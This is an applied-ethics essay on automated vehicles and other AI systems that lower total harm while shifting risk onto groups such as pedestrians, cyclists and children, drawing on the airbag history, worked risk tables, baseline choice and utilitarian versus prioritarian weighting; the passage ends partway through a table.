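# When AI reduces aggregate harm but shifts risk onto different people

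## The problem: fewer people harmed, but not the same people

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can reduce the total number of people harmed and still make some people less safe than they were. Automated cars might prevent most of the crashes that tired or drunk drivers cause, yet hit more pedestrians. A triage algorithm, which ranks patients by how urgently they need care, might save more patients overall but miss more emergencies in one group. Content moderation software might spare many users from abuse but delete harmless posts by people who write in a minority dialect. In each case, someone has to decide whether the lower total justifies using the system, and the people who bear the new risk may get little of the benefit.

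### A thousand fewer deaths

In *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think* (2013), the philosopher Patrick Lin considers two ways automated cars could reduce road deaths in the United States, which then numbered about 32,000 a year. He first supposes that the cars cut deaths by half. They might reach that net saving of 16,000 lives by saving 20,000 of the people who would have died and contributing to 4,000 new deaths. Lin then supposes that the best the cars can do is to reduce deaths by 1,000, and that they do it by saving all 32,000 people who would have died and killing 31,000 others. He thinks "we wouldn't be so quick to accept this trade", even though fewer people die in total.

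People who judge only by results have no obvious reason to hesitate, since 31,000 deaths are fewer than 32,000. They could add a rule that the people saved must outnumber the new victims by two to one, or three to one. Lin's milder case would pass at five to one, and the harsher one would fail. Lin objects that no principle picks out a particular ratio. Ordinary reactions do not settle the matter either. Lin reports that the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith put a similar dilemma to audiences, who were largely unconcerned as long as the cars saved more people than they killed.

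Lin connects the case with the non-identity problem, a puzzle about future people that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in the 1980s. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), Parfit imagined a community that chooses a risky energy policy over a safe one. Living standards are somewhat higher for two centuries, and then a catastrophe kills and injures thousands. But the choice of policy also affects who marries whom and when they conceive their children, so after two centuries nobody is alive who would have been born under the safe policy. The victims have lives worth living and would never have existed under the safe policy, so the risky policy was not worse for them. Many people find it natural to think that what is bad must be bad for someone, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls the person-affecting intuition. If they are right,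 the community did nothing wrong. Parfit rejected this conclusion and was inclined to think the objection to the risky policy was just as strong as if it had made particular people worse off.

Parfit's puzzle fits automated cars only loosely. He contrasted the risky policy with a technician who lazily fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills people who would have been born in any case. The technician's choice is worse for those people, and most road victims are in their position. A cyclist whom an automated car kills next spring is already alive and would otherwise have gone on living. Lin grants this and calls it clearly bad. Automated cars therefore leave some people worse off, and the difficulty is whether the larger number of survivors makes up for that, whereas Parfit had to explain what is wrong with a choice that leaves nobody worse off. His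 puzzle applies to cars only over generations. He asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways, and people born long after automated cars arrive could ask the same about those cars.

Lin also offers a defence of the cars. Most of the 32,000 people who die in a given year are victims of chance, and there is no apparent reason why they should be the ones to die. They have no special claim to be spared, and there is nothing wrong in itself with a different set of unlucky people taking their place. The new victims' rights are not violated either, if the right in question would have to be a right never to be in an accident, because nobody has such a right.

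This defence works only if chance really decides who is harmed. Suppose the cars' sensors fail mostly on people in wheelchairs. The engineers still could not name next year's victims, but they could say that wheelchair users were more likely to be among them. Those users could object that their danger came from a design that worked less well for them, and Lin's point about chance would not answer that objection.

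### Policies that already change who dies

In *Could Driverless Cars Harm People That Human Drivers Would Not?*, an article for the American National Standards Institute, the philosopher Ryan Jenkins argues that automated cars will "move the set" of people who get hurt as well as shrink it, as most large policies do. His example is the campaign against drunk driving. Because of it, many people who would have driven home drunk took a taxi or got a lift from a friend. Some of those trips presumably ended in crashes that killed people who would otherwise have lived, but nobody thinks this counts against the campaign. Jenkins argues that we should judge a policy by the net number of deaths and injuries we expect it to prevent.

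That is a good reply to anyone who objects to every change in who dies, since that objection would rule out nearly all public policy. But drunk driving is an easy case because a person who takes a taxi instead of driving drunk is safer, and so are the other people on the road. This reason is separate from the net number of deaths. The passenger who dies in the taxi made a choice that improved their odds and then had very bad luck. Before anyone knew how the evening would end, a campaigner could have defended the policy to that passenger, and to more or less everyone else, by pointing to their own safety.

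Suppose the campaign had saved just as many lives on balance but doubled the death rate of taxi drivers. Jenkins's measure would give the same result. But the taxi drivers could object that the campaign had sacrificed their safety for other people's, and the campaigner would owe them a justification beyond the net number of lives saved. Jenkins does not discuss a case in which one group's risk rises, and we cannot settle such a case from the drunk-driving example.

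### Harm, risk and baseline

A few terms help keep these cases apart. *Harm* is death, injury or another setback to a person's interests, such as the loss of timely treatment. A person can be harmed without being worse off overall, as in Parfit's example of a surgeon who scars a patient's face in saving the patient's sight. A *risk* is a chance of harm. A group's risk can conveniently be expressed as the share of its members expected to be harmed in a year. *Risk imposition* is acting in a way that exposes another person to a risk. Everyone who drives does this, as does a company that puts automated cars on the road.

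*Net harm reduction* is a fall in total harm, counting everyone affected, compared with what would have happened without the system. Whether a deployment achieves it can depend on the *baseline*, the situation it is compared with. The average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so an automated car may be safer than that average but more dangerous than a careful driver. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* quotes Germany's ethics code for automated vehicles, under which licensing such a system is justifiable only if it promises at least "a diminution in harm" compared with human driving. A regulator could satisfy that condition without asking who bears the remaining harm.

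Three situations can lie behind the same fall in the total:

- **A change of victims with no group worse off.** Different individuals come to harm than would have otherwise, but no identifiable group faces a higher risk than before. The campaign against drunk driving is like this, and so is Lin's thought experiment if chance alone picks the 31,000.
- **A shift onto a new group.** *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of a driving system that reduces total deaths but kills more of the emergency workers who attend crashes at the roadside. These workers now face a danger from which they were largely free.
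- **A shift onto a group already vulnerable.** The same paper has a more extreme case, in which total road deaths halve and pedestrian deaths double. If a country had 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them among pedestrians, it would now have 50, and 40 of the dead would be pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would have fallen from 80 to 10.

The last two are forms of *risk shift*, a rise in risk for an identifiable group caused by a change that lowers total harm. Engineers often call this *risk transfer*. A group can be both vulnerable in general and new to a particular danger, as small children seated in front of airbags were.

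### Airbags in the 1990s

Front airbags in American cars shifted risk in this way long before anyone proposed letting software drive, and the regulator kept careful counts. An airbag has less than 50 milliseconds to fill before the person in the seat starts to fly forward, so it has to inflate with great force, and anyone within two or three inches of the cover at that moment is hit hardest. Kahane (2006) explains in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* that the first generation was especially forceful because manufacturers had to protect adults without seat belts. Fewer than 15 percent of Americans wore belts in the early 1980s.

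An airbag cushioned adults who sat well back, but it could kill someone close to it in a low-speed crash they would otherwise have survived. Infants in rear-facing seats always had their heads close to the airbag cover, unbelted children slid towards the dashboard when the driver braked, and short drivers sat near the wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, had foreseen part of this danger and in 1991 warned parents not to put rear-facing seats in front of an airbag. But its earlier analyses had raised hopes that almost every group except infants would gain far more than it lost.

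By late 1995, statistical analyses of crash data pointed to a higher risk of death for children. NHTSA's detailed report of August 1996, *Fatality Reduction by Air Bags* (Kahane, 1996), found that airbags cut the risk of death by 11 percent for drivers and by somewhat more for front passengers aged 13 or older. For children under 13 the risk appeared to rise, although the data were still limited. By the end of 1995, passenger airbags had saved an estimated 88 people aged 13 or older and killed 14 children. A few months after the report, NHTSA's *The Safety Problem* (1996) called the situation "a serious dilemma". The agency calculated that if every car and light truck had the airbags of the day and nothing else changed, passenger airbags would save 714 people aged 13 or older each year and kill 128 children.

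Later official counts appeared in NHTSA's 2000 rule on improved airbags (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*), Kahane's 2006 evaluation, and NHTSA's 2010 retrospective, *Special Crash Investigations*.

| Count up to | Lives saved (estimate) | Deaths from airbags | Children among the dead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | 1,664 | 51 | 31 | NHTSA |
| Spring 2000 | 5,303 | 158 | 92 | NHTSA |
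| End of 2004 (saved), end of 2005 (deaths) | 16,905 | 264 | 166 | Kahane |
| 2008 | 27,022 | more than 290 | about 180 | NHTSA |

The two main columns rest on different kinds of evidence. Investigators confirmed the deaths one crash at a time. The number of lives saved is a statistical estimate based on comparing death rates in cars with and without airbags, and survivors generally can't know that an airbag saved them.

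The totals also combine two devices with very different records. Of the 1,664 people saved by November 1996, 1,500 were drivers, and driver airbags had killed 19. Passenger airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32, all but one of them children. Driver airbags therefore saved about 79 lives for each death they caused, and passenger airbags about five. The effect also depended on age. Kahane found that first-generation airbags made children aged 12 or under in the front seat 47 percent more likely to die in a frontal crash. The risk for infants more than tripled, while children of 11 and 12 were about half as likely to die as without the bag.

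The estimated benefit of airbags also depended on the baseline. In 2000 NHTSA expected airbags to save more than 3,200 lives a year once every vehicle had them, assuming that two-thirds of people wore seat belts. If 85 percent wore them, the estimate would drop to about 2,400.

The agency kept the airbags but worked to change their design and how people used them. In October 1995 it began urging parents to put children in the back seat, and in November 1996 it ordered blunter warning labels. In March 1997 it relaxed a crash test so that manufacturers could quickly fit less forceful bags. From January 1998 people at high risk could have an on-off switch installed. The 2000 rule required "advanced" airbags, phased in from 2003, which stay off when they detect a child or inflate gently enough to be much less dangerous. It also added dummies of a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old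 and a one-year-old to the crash tests, which until then had used a dummy of an average-sized man.

Some of these changes could have put the people whom the bags had been protecting at greater risk. NHTSA went ahead with the 1997 change even though it thought the risk of death for unbelted adults might rise by anything from almost nothing to 16 percent. In 2000, several safety and consumer groups wanted a 30 mph test of how well cars protect unbelted people. Manufacturers wanted 25 mph because they feared that the higher speed would force them to make the bags more powerful again. NHTSA chose 25 mph for the time being. It could not rule out some loss of protection in fast crashes, but it preferred the option with the least uncertainty for those who had been most at risk.

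Most of the feared harm did not occur. Kahane found that the less forceful bags cut front-seat children's risk of death in frontal crashes by 45 percent, with no significant change for drivers or for older passengers as a whole. Passengers aged 70 or over seemed to do worse with the new bags, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the comparisons, and there was no similar pattern among older drivers. Airbag deaths peaked at 53 in 1997, including 31 children, according to the trade publication Automotive Fleet. NHTSA confirmed one in 2008. Parents contributed greatly to this decline. In 1996, 78 percent of those surveyed thought it safe for a child of eight or under to ride in front of an airbag, and by 2002 only 18 percent did.

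### Three ways to judge the trade

In November 1996, however, the redesigned bags were not yet on sale, and carmakers were still fitting the old ones in millions of new cars a year. Whether it was right to keep doing so in the meantime depends on how much a reduction in total harm can justify.

*Aggregative* ethics adds up harms and benefits across people, so many gains can outweigh one person's loss. On this view, the old passenger airbags were worth having as long as they saved more people than they killed and nothing better was available.

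*Contractualists* hold that a principle must be justifiable to each person it affects individually. They would compare the objection of one child endangered by the airbag with that of one adult who would have to go without it, and would not add up the adults' objections.

*Rights-based* ethics starts from claims that people hold against others, such as a claim not to be killed or put in serious danger without consent. Reducing total harm does not by itself override such a claim. On this view, what matters is whether fitting the airbags violated one. The children's added danger came from a device that other people had designed and installed, so Lin's point that nobody has a right to a life without accidents does not settle the question.

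## Working out who gains and who loses

All three approaches depend on how many people a system harms, how many it saves, and how each person's risk changes. An assessor can set these out in a before-and-after table. To build one, the assessor chooses a baseline, lists everyone the system could harm or protect, and divides them into groups. For each group, the assessor then records the number of people harmed and the risk per person, with and without the system.

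In an invented city of one million people, 900,000 travel by car and 100,000 walk or cycle. For now, we assume that nobody does both.

| Group | People | Yearly deaths without automated cars | Yearly deaths with them | Yearly risk per 100,000 without them | Yearly risk per 100,000 with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car travellers | 900,000 | 90 | 40 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Walkers and cyclists | 100,000 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
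| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 100 | 65 | 10 | 6.5 |

Automated cars prevent a net 35 deaths a year in the city, where everyone starts with the same chance of dying on the road. Each car traveller's yearly risk falls by about 5.6 in 100,000, while each walker's or cyclist's rises by 15 in 100,000, leaving a walker or cyclist more than five times as likely to die as a car traveller. Each walker or cyclist loses 2.7 times as much as each car traveller gains, so total deaths fall only because nine times as many people gain. These figures are for one design, and the makers could have chosen a more cautious one.

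The table needs risks as well as numbers of deaths because death counts alone don't show how much each person gains or loses. In *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2021) imagines an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. It saves a net 900 lives, but Goodall thinks it may not be acceptable, because one class of road user should not benefit at the expense of another. He doesn't give the sizes of the two groups in this example. If there were ten occupants for every pedestrian, each pedestrian would lose as much safety as each occupant gained, and if there were fifty, each pedestrian would lose five times as much.

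### Choosing the baseline

The "without" columns are predictions. Last year's deaths are a reasonable guide to next year's, but roads, cars and drivers change even if nobody deploys an automated vehicle. The assessor also has to decide whether to compare the system with average human drivers or with careful ones.

Goodall estimated how much difference this makes from a study that recorded more than 3,500 American drivers on the road. Overall, the drivers crashed 20.2 times per million miles. When they were sober, rested, attentive and cautious, they crashed about 13.5 times, a third less. If careful driving also cut deaths in the invented city by a third, human drivers would be involved in about 67 deaths a year, and automated cars would save two lives instead of 35. Deaths among walkers and cyclists would rise from about 7 to 25. This is only an illustration, since the American study counted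 crashes of every severity, including bumps that did no damage. But it suggests that much of a system's apparent benefit can come from comparing it with bad drivers.

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law scholar William Widen imagine a new automated car, full of safety equipment, driving on empty city streets in fair weather. Its maker compares it with the average human driver, whose car is 12 years old and who sometimes drives in snow, at twilight or on dangerous secondary roads. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A company could appear to have a far better driver than the average human just by keeping its cars on safer roads. A fair baseline would weight human crash rates by the mix of roads, weather and traffic that the automated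 cars actually meet.

Correcting for where vehicles are driven can greatly change a comparison of their crash rates. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) examined a manufacturer's crash reports for partly automated vehicles. According to PAVE, a coalition for public education about automated vehicles, the more automated vehicles appeared to have a 43 percent lower crash rate than the less automated ones. The difference shrank to 10 percent once Goodall accounted for how much of the driving took place on freeways.

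Lawmakers have found it hard to settle on a baseline too. The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists three that the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had put forward: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and requires the roads to be safer with them than they would otherwise be. The government asked the public what "careful and competent" means but got no clear definition, and it now proposes to judge vehicles by behaviour such as anticipating hazards. If "safer" means fewer deaths in total, the invented city's cars would meet the second requirement despite the extra deaths among walkers and cyclists.

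Even a baseline with the right roads and drivers can be misleading if the cars have different equipment. Koopman and Widen call one version of this problem a *risk subsidy*. Suppose an old fleet is involved in 100 deaths a year. Fitting every car with automatic emergency braking would reduce that to 85, but a company adds both the braking and a computer driver, and the result is 90. That is ten fewer deaths than with the old fleet, but five more than if people drove the same new cars. Comparing only the old fleet with the new cars would miss the five additional deaths, because the braking prevents more deaths than the computer driver adds.

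Koopman and Widen think the public might regard a safety claim of this kind as misrepresentation. The company could reply that without automation nobody would have bought the new cars, so the old fleet is the right comparison. That would be a good answer if it were true. But if regulators could require the braking on its own, the table should have a third column for cars with the braking and a human driver. Koopman and Widen suggest that something similar has already happened, citing Goodall's 2023 study for an 11 percent higher crash rate with an automated feature on than with it off. But according to PAVE's summary of that study, 11 percent is how much adjusting for drivers' ages would raise the reported crash rates, so the figure is weak evidence for a real risk subsidy.

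### Listing everyone exposed

The people who buy or ride in automated cars are easy to identify, and their safety is good for business, but others who are affected may never use the system. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, work through an imaginary robotaxi service in a city centre. The possible beneficiaries they list include passengers, pedestrians and local residents, workers, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. They propose recording each group's benefits in one table and its remaining risks in another before judging whether the distribution is fair. The tables make it easy to spot anyone who faces substantial risks for little benefit.

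Some of these people would not appear in crash records. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, mentions robotaxis that stop in a traffic lane and block emergency vehicles. A patient who dies because an ambulance came late belongs in the table, and so do future road users. Koopman and Widen note that a company that puts immature cars on the road, hoping to learn from them, endangers today's road users for the sake of later ones. A table that covers only the first year would leave out that later benefit, and one that covers thirty years could obscure the early deaths because many more lives would be saved overall.

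Buses can look safer or more dangerous than cars, depending on whether deaths are counted inside or outside the vehicle. In Goodall's figures for the United States from 2008 to 2017, bus passengers died at about a twentieth of the rate of people in cars, mile for mile. But per mile travelled, buses were involved in twice as many deaths of people outside the vehicle as cars were. Part of the reason is that buses drive slowly through crowded streets. Per hour on the road, they were involved in slightly fewer outside deaths than cars. The comparison of outside deaths also doesn't account for how many people each vehicle carries.

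The unit of measurement can change who appears to gain or lose. Goodall recommends using vehicle-miles and vehicle-hours together, since a company could improve its rate per mile by driving on deserted freeways and its rate per hour by leaving cars idling in a car park. Deaths per person also matter in a table about people. Koopman warns that cheap automated travel could increase the distance people cover. If the death rate per mile fell by 20 percent and traffic grew by 30 percent, deaths would rise by 4 percent. The number of people in each group can change too. If walking became so dangerous that half the city's walkers gave it up, fewer walkers would die, but it would be odd to count that as an improvement in their safety. It is better to define groups by how people travelled before automated cars arrived and to follow those people afterwards.

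### People spared and new victims

In the invented city, yearly deaths among walkers and cyclists rise from 10 to 25. This could mean that the original ten victims still die along with 15 people who would otherwise have lived, that the automated cars save all ten and kill 25 others, or anything in between. Similarly, the fall in car travellers' deaths from 90 to 40 could mean anything from 50 people spared and no new victims to 90 spared and 40 new victims. For the city as a whole, automated cars spare between 50 and 100 people a year and kill between 15 and 65 who would otherwise have lived.

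In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) shows that this uncertainty generally remains however much data we collect. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system, so even a perfect experiment shows only how often harm occurs in each condition. Kallus gives the example of a website with two versions, where half the users shown each version click a button. The choice of version might make no difference to anyone, or half of all users might click only if shown the first version and the other half only if shown the second.

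The data do provide a range. Suppose a share *p* of a group would be harmed without the system and a share *q* is harmed with it. The share harmed only because of the system is at least *q* − *p*, or zero if *q* is smaller than *p*, and at most the smaller of *q* and 1 − *p*. Road deaths are rare, so the upper limit is *q*, and the range for walkers and cyclists is 15 to 25 new victims.

A fall in deaths within a group does not show that a company harmed nobody in that group. In a table of deaths by group, Patrick Lin's case of 32,000 people saved and 31,000 others killed would look the same as a case in which 1,000 people are saved and nobody new dies. The table can show risk shifting between groups, but not how many people within each group died who would otherwise have lived.

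### Statistical and intentional transfers

A table also can't show whether anyone meant to raise a group's risk. Koopman and Widen call a risk shift *statistical risk transfer* when it results from how crashes happen to be distributed, as when a computer driver repeatedly crashes at emergency scenes. *Intentional risk transfer* results from a design decision about whom to endanger. The usual example is a car that cannot avoid killing someone and follows instructions about whom to hit.

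As Koopman and Widen read it, Germany's ethics code for automated vehicles forbids cars from saving their occupants by sacrificing a bystander who gets no benefit from the automation, though it leaves some room for reducing the number of innocent people harmed. Until there is agreement on something better, they suggest that once the software predicts that the car is likely to hurt someone, it may brake or steer to reduce the harm but may not endanger anyone who was not already in danger. Under this rule, a car heading for a tree would not be allowed to swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers.

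Koopman and Widen expect unavoidable choices of this kind to make up only a small fraction of crashes, so most of the risk that a table records will probably have shifted statistically. Such a shift may still not be entirely accidental. Suppose a company learns from its first year of crashes that its cars hit cyclists unusually often, and it decides not to change the software. It has made that decision knowing which group is at greater risk, even though it has not selected any victims. A table could usefully note beside each figure what the company knew and when.

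### Small groups and the rule of three

The figures for the invented city are exact, but in practice an assessor has to estimate each group's risk from the harm observed so far, and a small group may have had none. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, cautions that recording no events does not show that a treatment is harmless. It recommends using the rule of three to estimate how large the risk could still be. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk is about 3/*n*.

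The same rule applies to miles driven. Suppose a kind of harm happens on average once every 10 million miles. The chance of driving *m* million miles without it is *e*^(−*m*/10), which is about 5 percent when *m* is 30. If the true rate were higher, the chance would be even smaller. So a company needs about 30 million miles without that harm to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is no higher than one per 10 million miles.

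Even a safe car could easily fail a test that requires 30 million miles without an event. A car that averages exactly one event per 10 million miles would pass only 5 percent of the time, and a car twice as safe would pass 22 percent of the time. A car ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time. If one event occurs, the company needs about 47 million miles instead of 30 million.

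Deaths are much rarer than that. Koopman and Widen give the American rate as about one per 74 million miles, so showing that a fleet does no worse would take some 220 million miles without a death of any kind. Pedestrians are a little under a fifth of those killed on American roads, so ruling out a rise in their death rate would take around 1.2 billion miles without a pedestrian death. For a group that accounts for one road death in 100, as users of some mobility aid might, it would take about 22 billion. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, applies the rule separately to subgroups by age and gender. The same reasoning holds on the road, where evidence that cars are safe for people in general does not establish that they are safe for wheelchair users.

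It could thus take a company years longer to rule out an increase in deaths among a small group than to prove that it had reduced total deaths. Koopman, writing in 2026, thought that no company yet had enough data for a credible conclusion even about total deaths. Injuries and minor crashes are more common and can be assessed sooner, but Koopman and Widen question how well they predict deaths. They also point out that a single faulty software update could cause a cluster of serious crashes, whereas the rule of three assumes independent events and a constant risk. For small groups, an assessor should therefore enter a range in the table instead of a zero. Direct tests, such as whether the sensors recognise a wheelchair at night, may be more informative than waiting for crashes.

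### How the choice of groups changes the result

An assessor who used only the "Everyone" row of the city's table would miss the risk shift. The combined row for walkers and cyclists could hide another in the same way. Suppose there are 50,000 of each. Without automated cars, 2 walkers and 8 cyclists die, for a total of 10. With them, 22 walkers and 3 cyclists die, for a total of 25. Walkers are then 11 times as likely to die as before, and cyclists less than half as likely. Dividing the row also narrows the range for the number of new victims, as Kallus found that finer groups generally do. At least 20 walkers must be new victims, whereas the combined row implied a minimum of only 15 new victims.

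Koopman and Widen give a more disturbing example, in which total deaths halve but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. A table with rows only for car occupants and pedestrians would not show this. They suggest looking separately at groups such as road workers, children, older people, people with impaired sight, hearing or mobility, people with darker skin, and people wearing distinctive ethnic clothing.

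The choice of groups can also make it look as if risk has shifted from some people to others. The city's table treats drivers and people who walk or cycle as separate groups with no overlap. Suppose instead that all one million residents split their travel between cars and walking or cycling in the same way. There are still 40 deaths in cars and 25 on foot or bicycle, so a table organised by type of trip still shows walking and cycling becoming deadlier. But each resident's yearly risk of dying in a car has fallen from 9 to 4 per 100,000, while their risk of dying on foot or bicycle has risen from 1 to 2.5. Each resident's total risk has fallen from 10 to 6.5, so no group of people is worse off.

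In most cities, many drivers also walk, but some people never travel by car because they are too young, too ill or too poor. Koopman imagines a case in which affluent robotaxi riders face no risk of death and the risk to less affluent pedestrians triples. On American figures, total road deaths would still fall by almost half. Whether this shifts risk between people depends on how many of those pedestrians can also afford to ride, so the table should have a separate row for people who cannot.

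Chance can also make risk seem to shift when it hasn't. If an assessor tests 20 separate groups, each with a 5 percent probability of a false alarm, there is a 64 percent probability that at least one will seem worse off when nobody's risk has changed. A false shift is even easier to find if the assessor looks at the victims first and then defines a group around them, such as people who cross a certain street on weekday evenings. The best protection is to choose the groups before the results come in, using characteristics that could plausibly affect how the system treats people or how badly a crash would hurt them. Even then, each further division makes a shift harder to hide but leaves fewer events with which to detect it.

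## Adding up harms and benefits

The simplest way to use a finished before-and-after table is to read only the row for everyone. Automated cars would cut the invented city's road deaths from 100 a year to 65, so on this reasoning the city should have them. Utilitarians take the same approach to every decision. They hold that the best option is the one with the greatest total well-being:

*U* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ

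Here *u*₁ is the first person's well-being, *u*₂ the second's, and so on for all *n* people affected.

A count of deaths only approximates this sum. If both would have lived to 80, a child who dies at 8 loses 72 years and a person who dies at 50 loses 30, so a utilitarian would normally count the child's death as worse. Utilitarians also need a common unit for different people's gains and losses. The economist John Harsanyi accepted this in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), but he thought economists and philosophers had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing ordinary pleasures and misfortunes. In the city, we can mostly avoid the problem by assuming that the victims in both groups are alike in age and health, so every death is equally bad.

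The next table adds the more cautious design. We can call the one considered so far the open design.

| Option | Deaths, car travellers | Deaths, walkers and cyclists | Total | Risk per 100,000, car travellers | Risk per 100,000, walkers and cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automated cars | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Open design | 40 | 25 | 65 | 4.4 | 25 |
| Cautious design | 58 | 10 | 68 | 6.4 | 10 |

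The cautious design makes people in cars safer and does not change the risk to pedestrians and cyclists. Someone who judges by total lives saved would still choose the open design, which saves three more a year.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that impartiality requires adding up harms and benefits. Suppose a person must choose a policy for the city and has an equal chance of being any of its residents. Without automated cars, their yearly risk of dying on the road is 10 in 100,000. Under the open design, they have a 90 percent chance of being a car traveller and a 10 percent chance of being a walker or cyclist, so their risk is 0.9 × 4.44 + 0.1 × 25, or about 6.5 in 100,000. Under the cautious design it is 6.8, so if they want to stay alive they will choose the open design.

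The same reasoning applies to any policy. A person with an equal chance of being anyone in the population has an expected well-being equal to the average. If the population's size is fixed, the policy with the highest average also has the highest total.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that under expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, attitudes to risk make no difference when only two outcomes are possible. The better option is the one that makes the better outcome more likely. So if all that matters is whether the chooser lives or dies, even a nervous chooser should prefer 6.5 to 6.8, and has no reason to give extra weight to the possibility of turning out to be a cyclist.

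The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to find principles of justice for a whole society, but he did not let the choosers use probabilities. They had to make the worst position as good as possible. That rule would exclude the open design in the city's table, because the walkers' risk of 25 in 100,000 is the highest anyone faces under any option.

Harsanyi had another argument, which does not require anyone to imagine being someone else. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain it with two people dividing fruit, but it works with deaths too. Suppose that under one policy a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both live or both die. Under another, exactly one of them dies, and a coin toss decides which. Ann has a 50 percent chance of living either way, and so does Bob. Harsanyi assumed that if two policies give everyone equally good prospects, the policies are equally good. He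 also assumed that we should rank policies by their expected value. If an outcome in which nobody dies has a badness of zero, it follows that

½ × badness(both die) = ½ × badness(only Ann dies) + ½ × badness(only Bob dies)

Doubling each side shows that the badness of both deaths equals the badness of Ann's plus the badness of Bob's. If we are impartial between them, two deaths are exactly twice as bad as one. The argument extends to any number of people, so anyone who denies that the badness of deaths adds up this way has to reject one of its assumptions.

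### The cost of waiting for better cars

Adding up harms and benefits can also give a reason to deploy AI sooner. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that its researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves built to estimate how many Americans would die on the roads under different rules for introducing automated cars. In one scenario, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and eventually account for 80 percent of all miles travelled. In another, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which do not arrive until 2040 but then spread faster. By 2070, the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000.

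Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all of them, and in most it also saved more in the near term. Part of the reason is simply that the cars have more years in which to prevent crashes. The researchers also expected cars to improve faster if they drove more miles. Kalra did not conclude that regulators should approve any car that beats the average driver, because a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry altogether. She thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better and nearly perfect. (Her husband had co-founded a company that makes automated vehicles, which RAND says had no influence on the work.)

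These are estimates of total deaths, so the 1.1 million could be the net result of saving many more car occupants and killing 15,000 additional pedestrians before 2035, and the argument for early introduction would be just as strong. Kalra and Groves make a good case that waiting for perfection would lead to many more deaths. But in the city, the cautious design would prevent 32 of the 35 deaths that the open design prevents. If the cautious design is ready just as soon, the city can avoid nearly all the deaths that waiting would cause without putting walkers and cyclists in more danger.

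### The objection from the losing side

A cyclist might accept all these figures and still ask why other people's safety should make up for her own greater danger. Harsanyi's imagined chooser has an answer, because that chooser accepts a small chance of being a cyclist in exchange for a large chance of being a safer car traveller. But the real cyclist bears all the extra risk, while other people receive the benefit. The total would be the same if the city's 65 deaths were spread evenly over all its residents, so it doesn't explain why the danger should fall on her.

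Utilitarians can reply that refusing the cars also leaves people to die. Without the cars, 50 more car travellers die each year than under the open design, and each could ask why cyclists' safety should come before theirs. The reply is weaker when the cautious design is available. Compared with that design, the open design leads to 18 fewer deaths among car travellers but 15 more among walkers and cyclists, and a utilitarian can prefer it only by adding up the lives on each side.

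The sum can also include more than deaths. If walkers become afraid, or parents stop letting children cycle to school, utilitarians should count those losses. Because the designs differ by only three deaths, those losses could easily change the result. But this defence depends on how people react. If the walkers never learned that their risk had risen, there would be less fear to count, but they would have just as much reason to object.

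Another reply is that people who lose from one policy gain from others, so everyone does well in the long run if officials always choose the policy with the lowest total harm. That may be true of people whose luck varies. It is less convincing for someone too poor or too ill to travel by car, who could easily lose from the next road policy too.

### Giving more weight to some people

Prioritarians accept that we should add up benefits, but they think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Instead of adding well-being directly, they first apply a function *g* that rises ever more slowly:

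*V* = *g*(*u*₁) + *g*(*u*₂) + … + *g*(*u*ₙ)

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which a prioritarian adds up the square roots of people's well-being. If two people have five units each, their total well-being is ten, the same as if one has ten units and the other none. But √5 + √5 is about 4.5, while √10 + √0 is about 3.2, so a prioritarian prefers the equal division. Harsanyi's theorem does not exclude this view. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem shows only that we should add up some quantity for each person, and that this quantity need not be well-being itself.

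For the city it is convenient to express priority as a weight *w* on each death of a walker or cyclist, with a car traveller's death counting as 1. The weighted totals are then:

- No automated cars: 90 + 10*w*
- Open design: 40 + 25*w*
- Cautious design: 58 + 10*w*

The open design is worse than no automated cars if 40 + 25*w* is greater than 90 + 10*w*, which is true if *w* is above 50/15, or about 3.33. It is worse than the cautious design if *w* is above 18/15, or 1.2. The cautious design is better than no automated cars at any weight.

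| Weight on a walker's or cyclist's death | No automated cars | Open design | Cautious design | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
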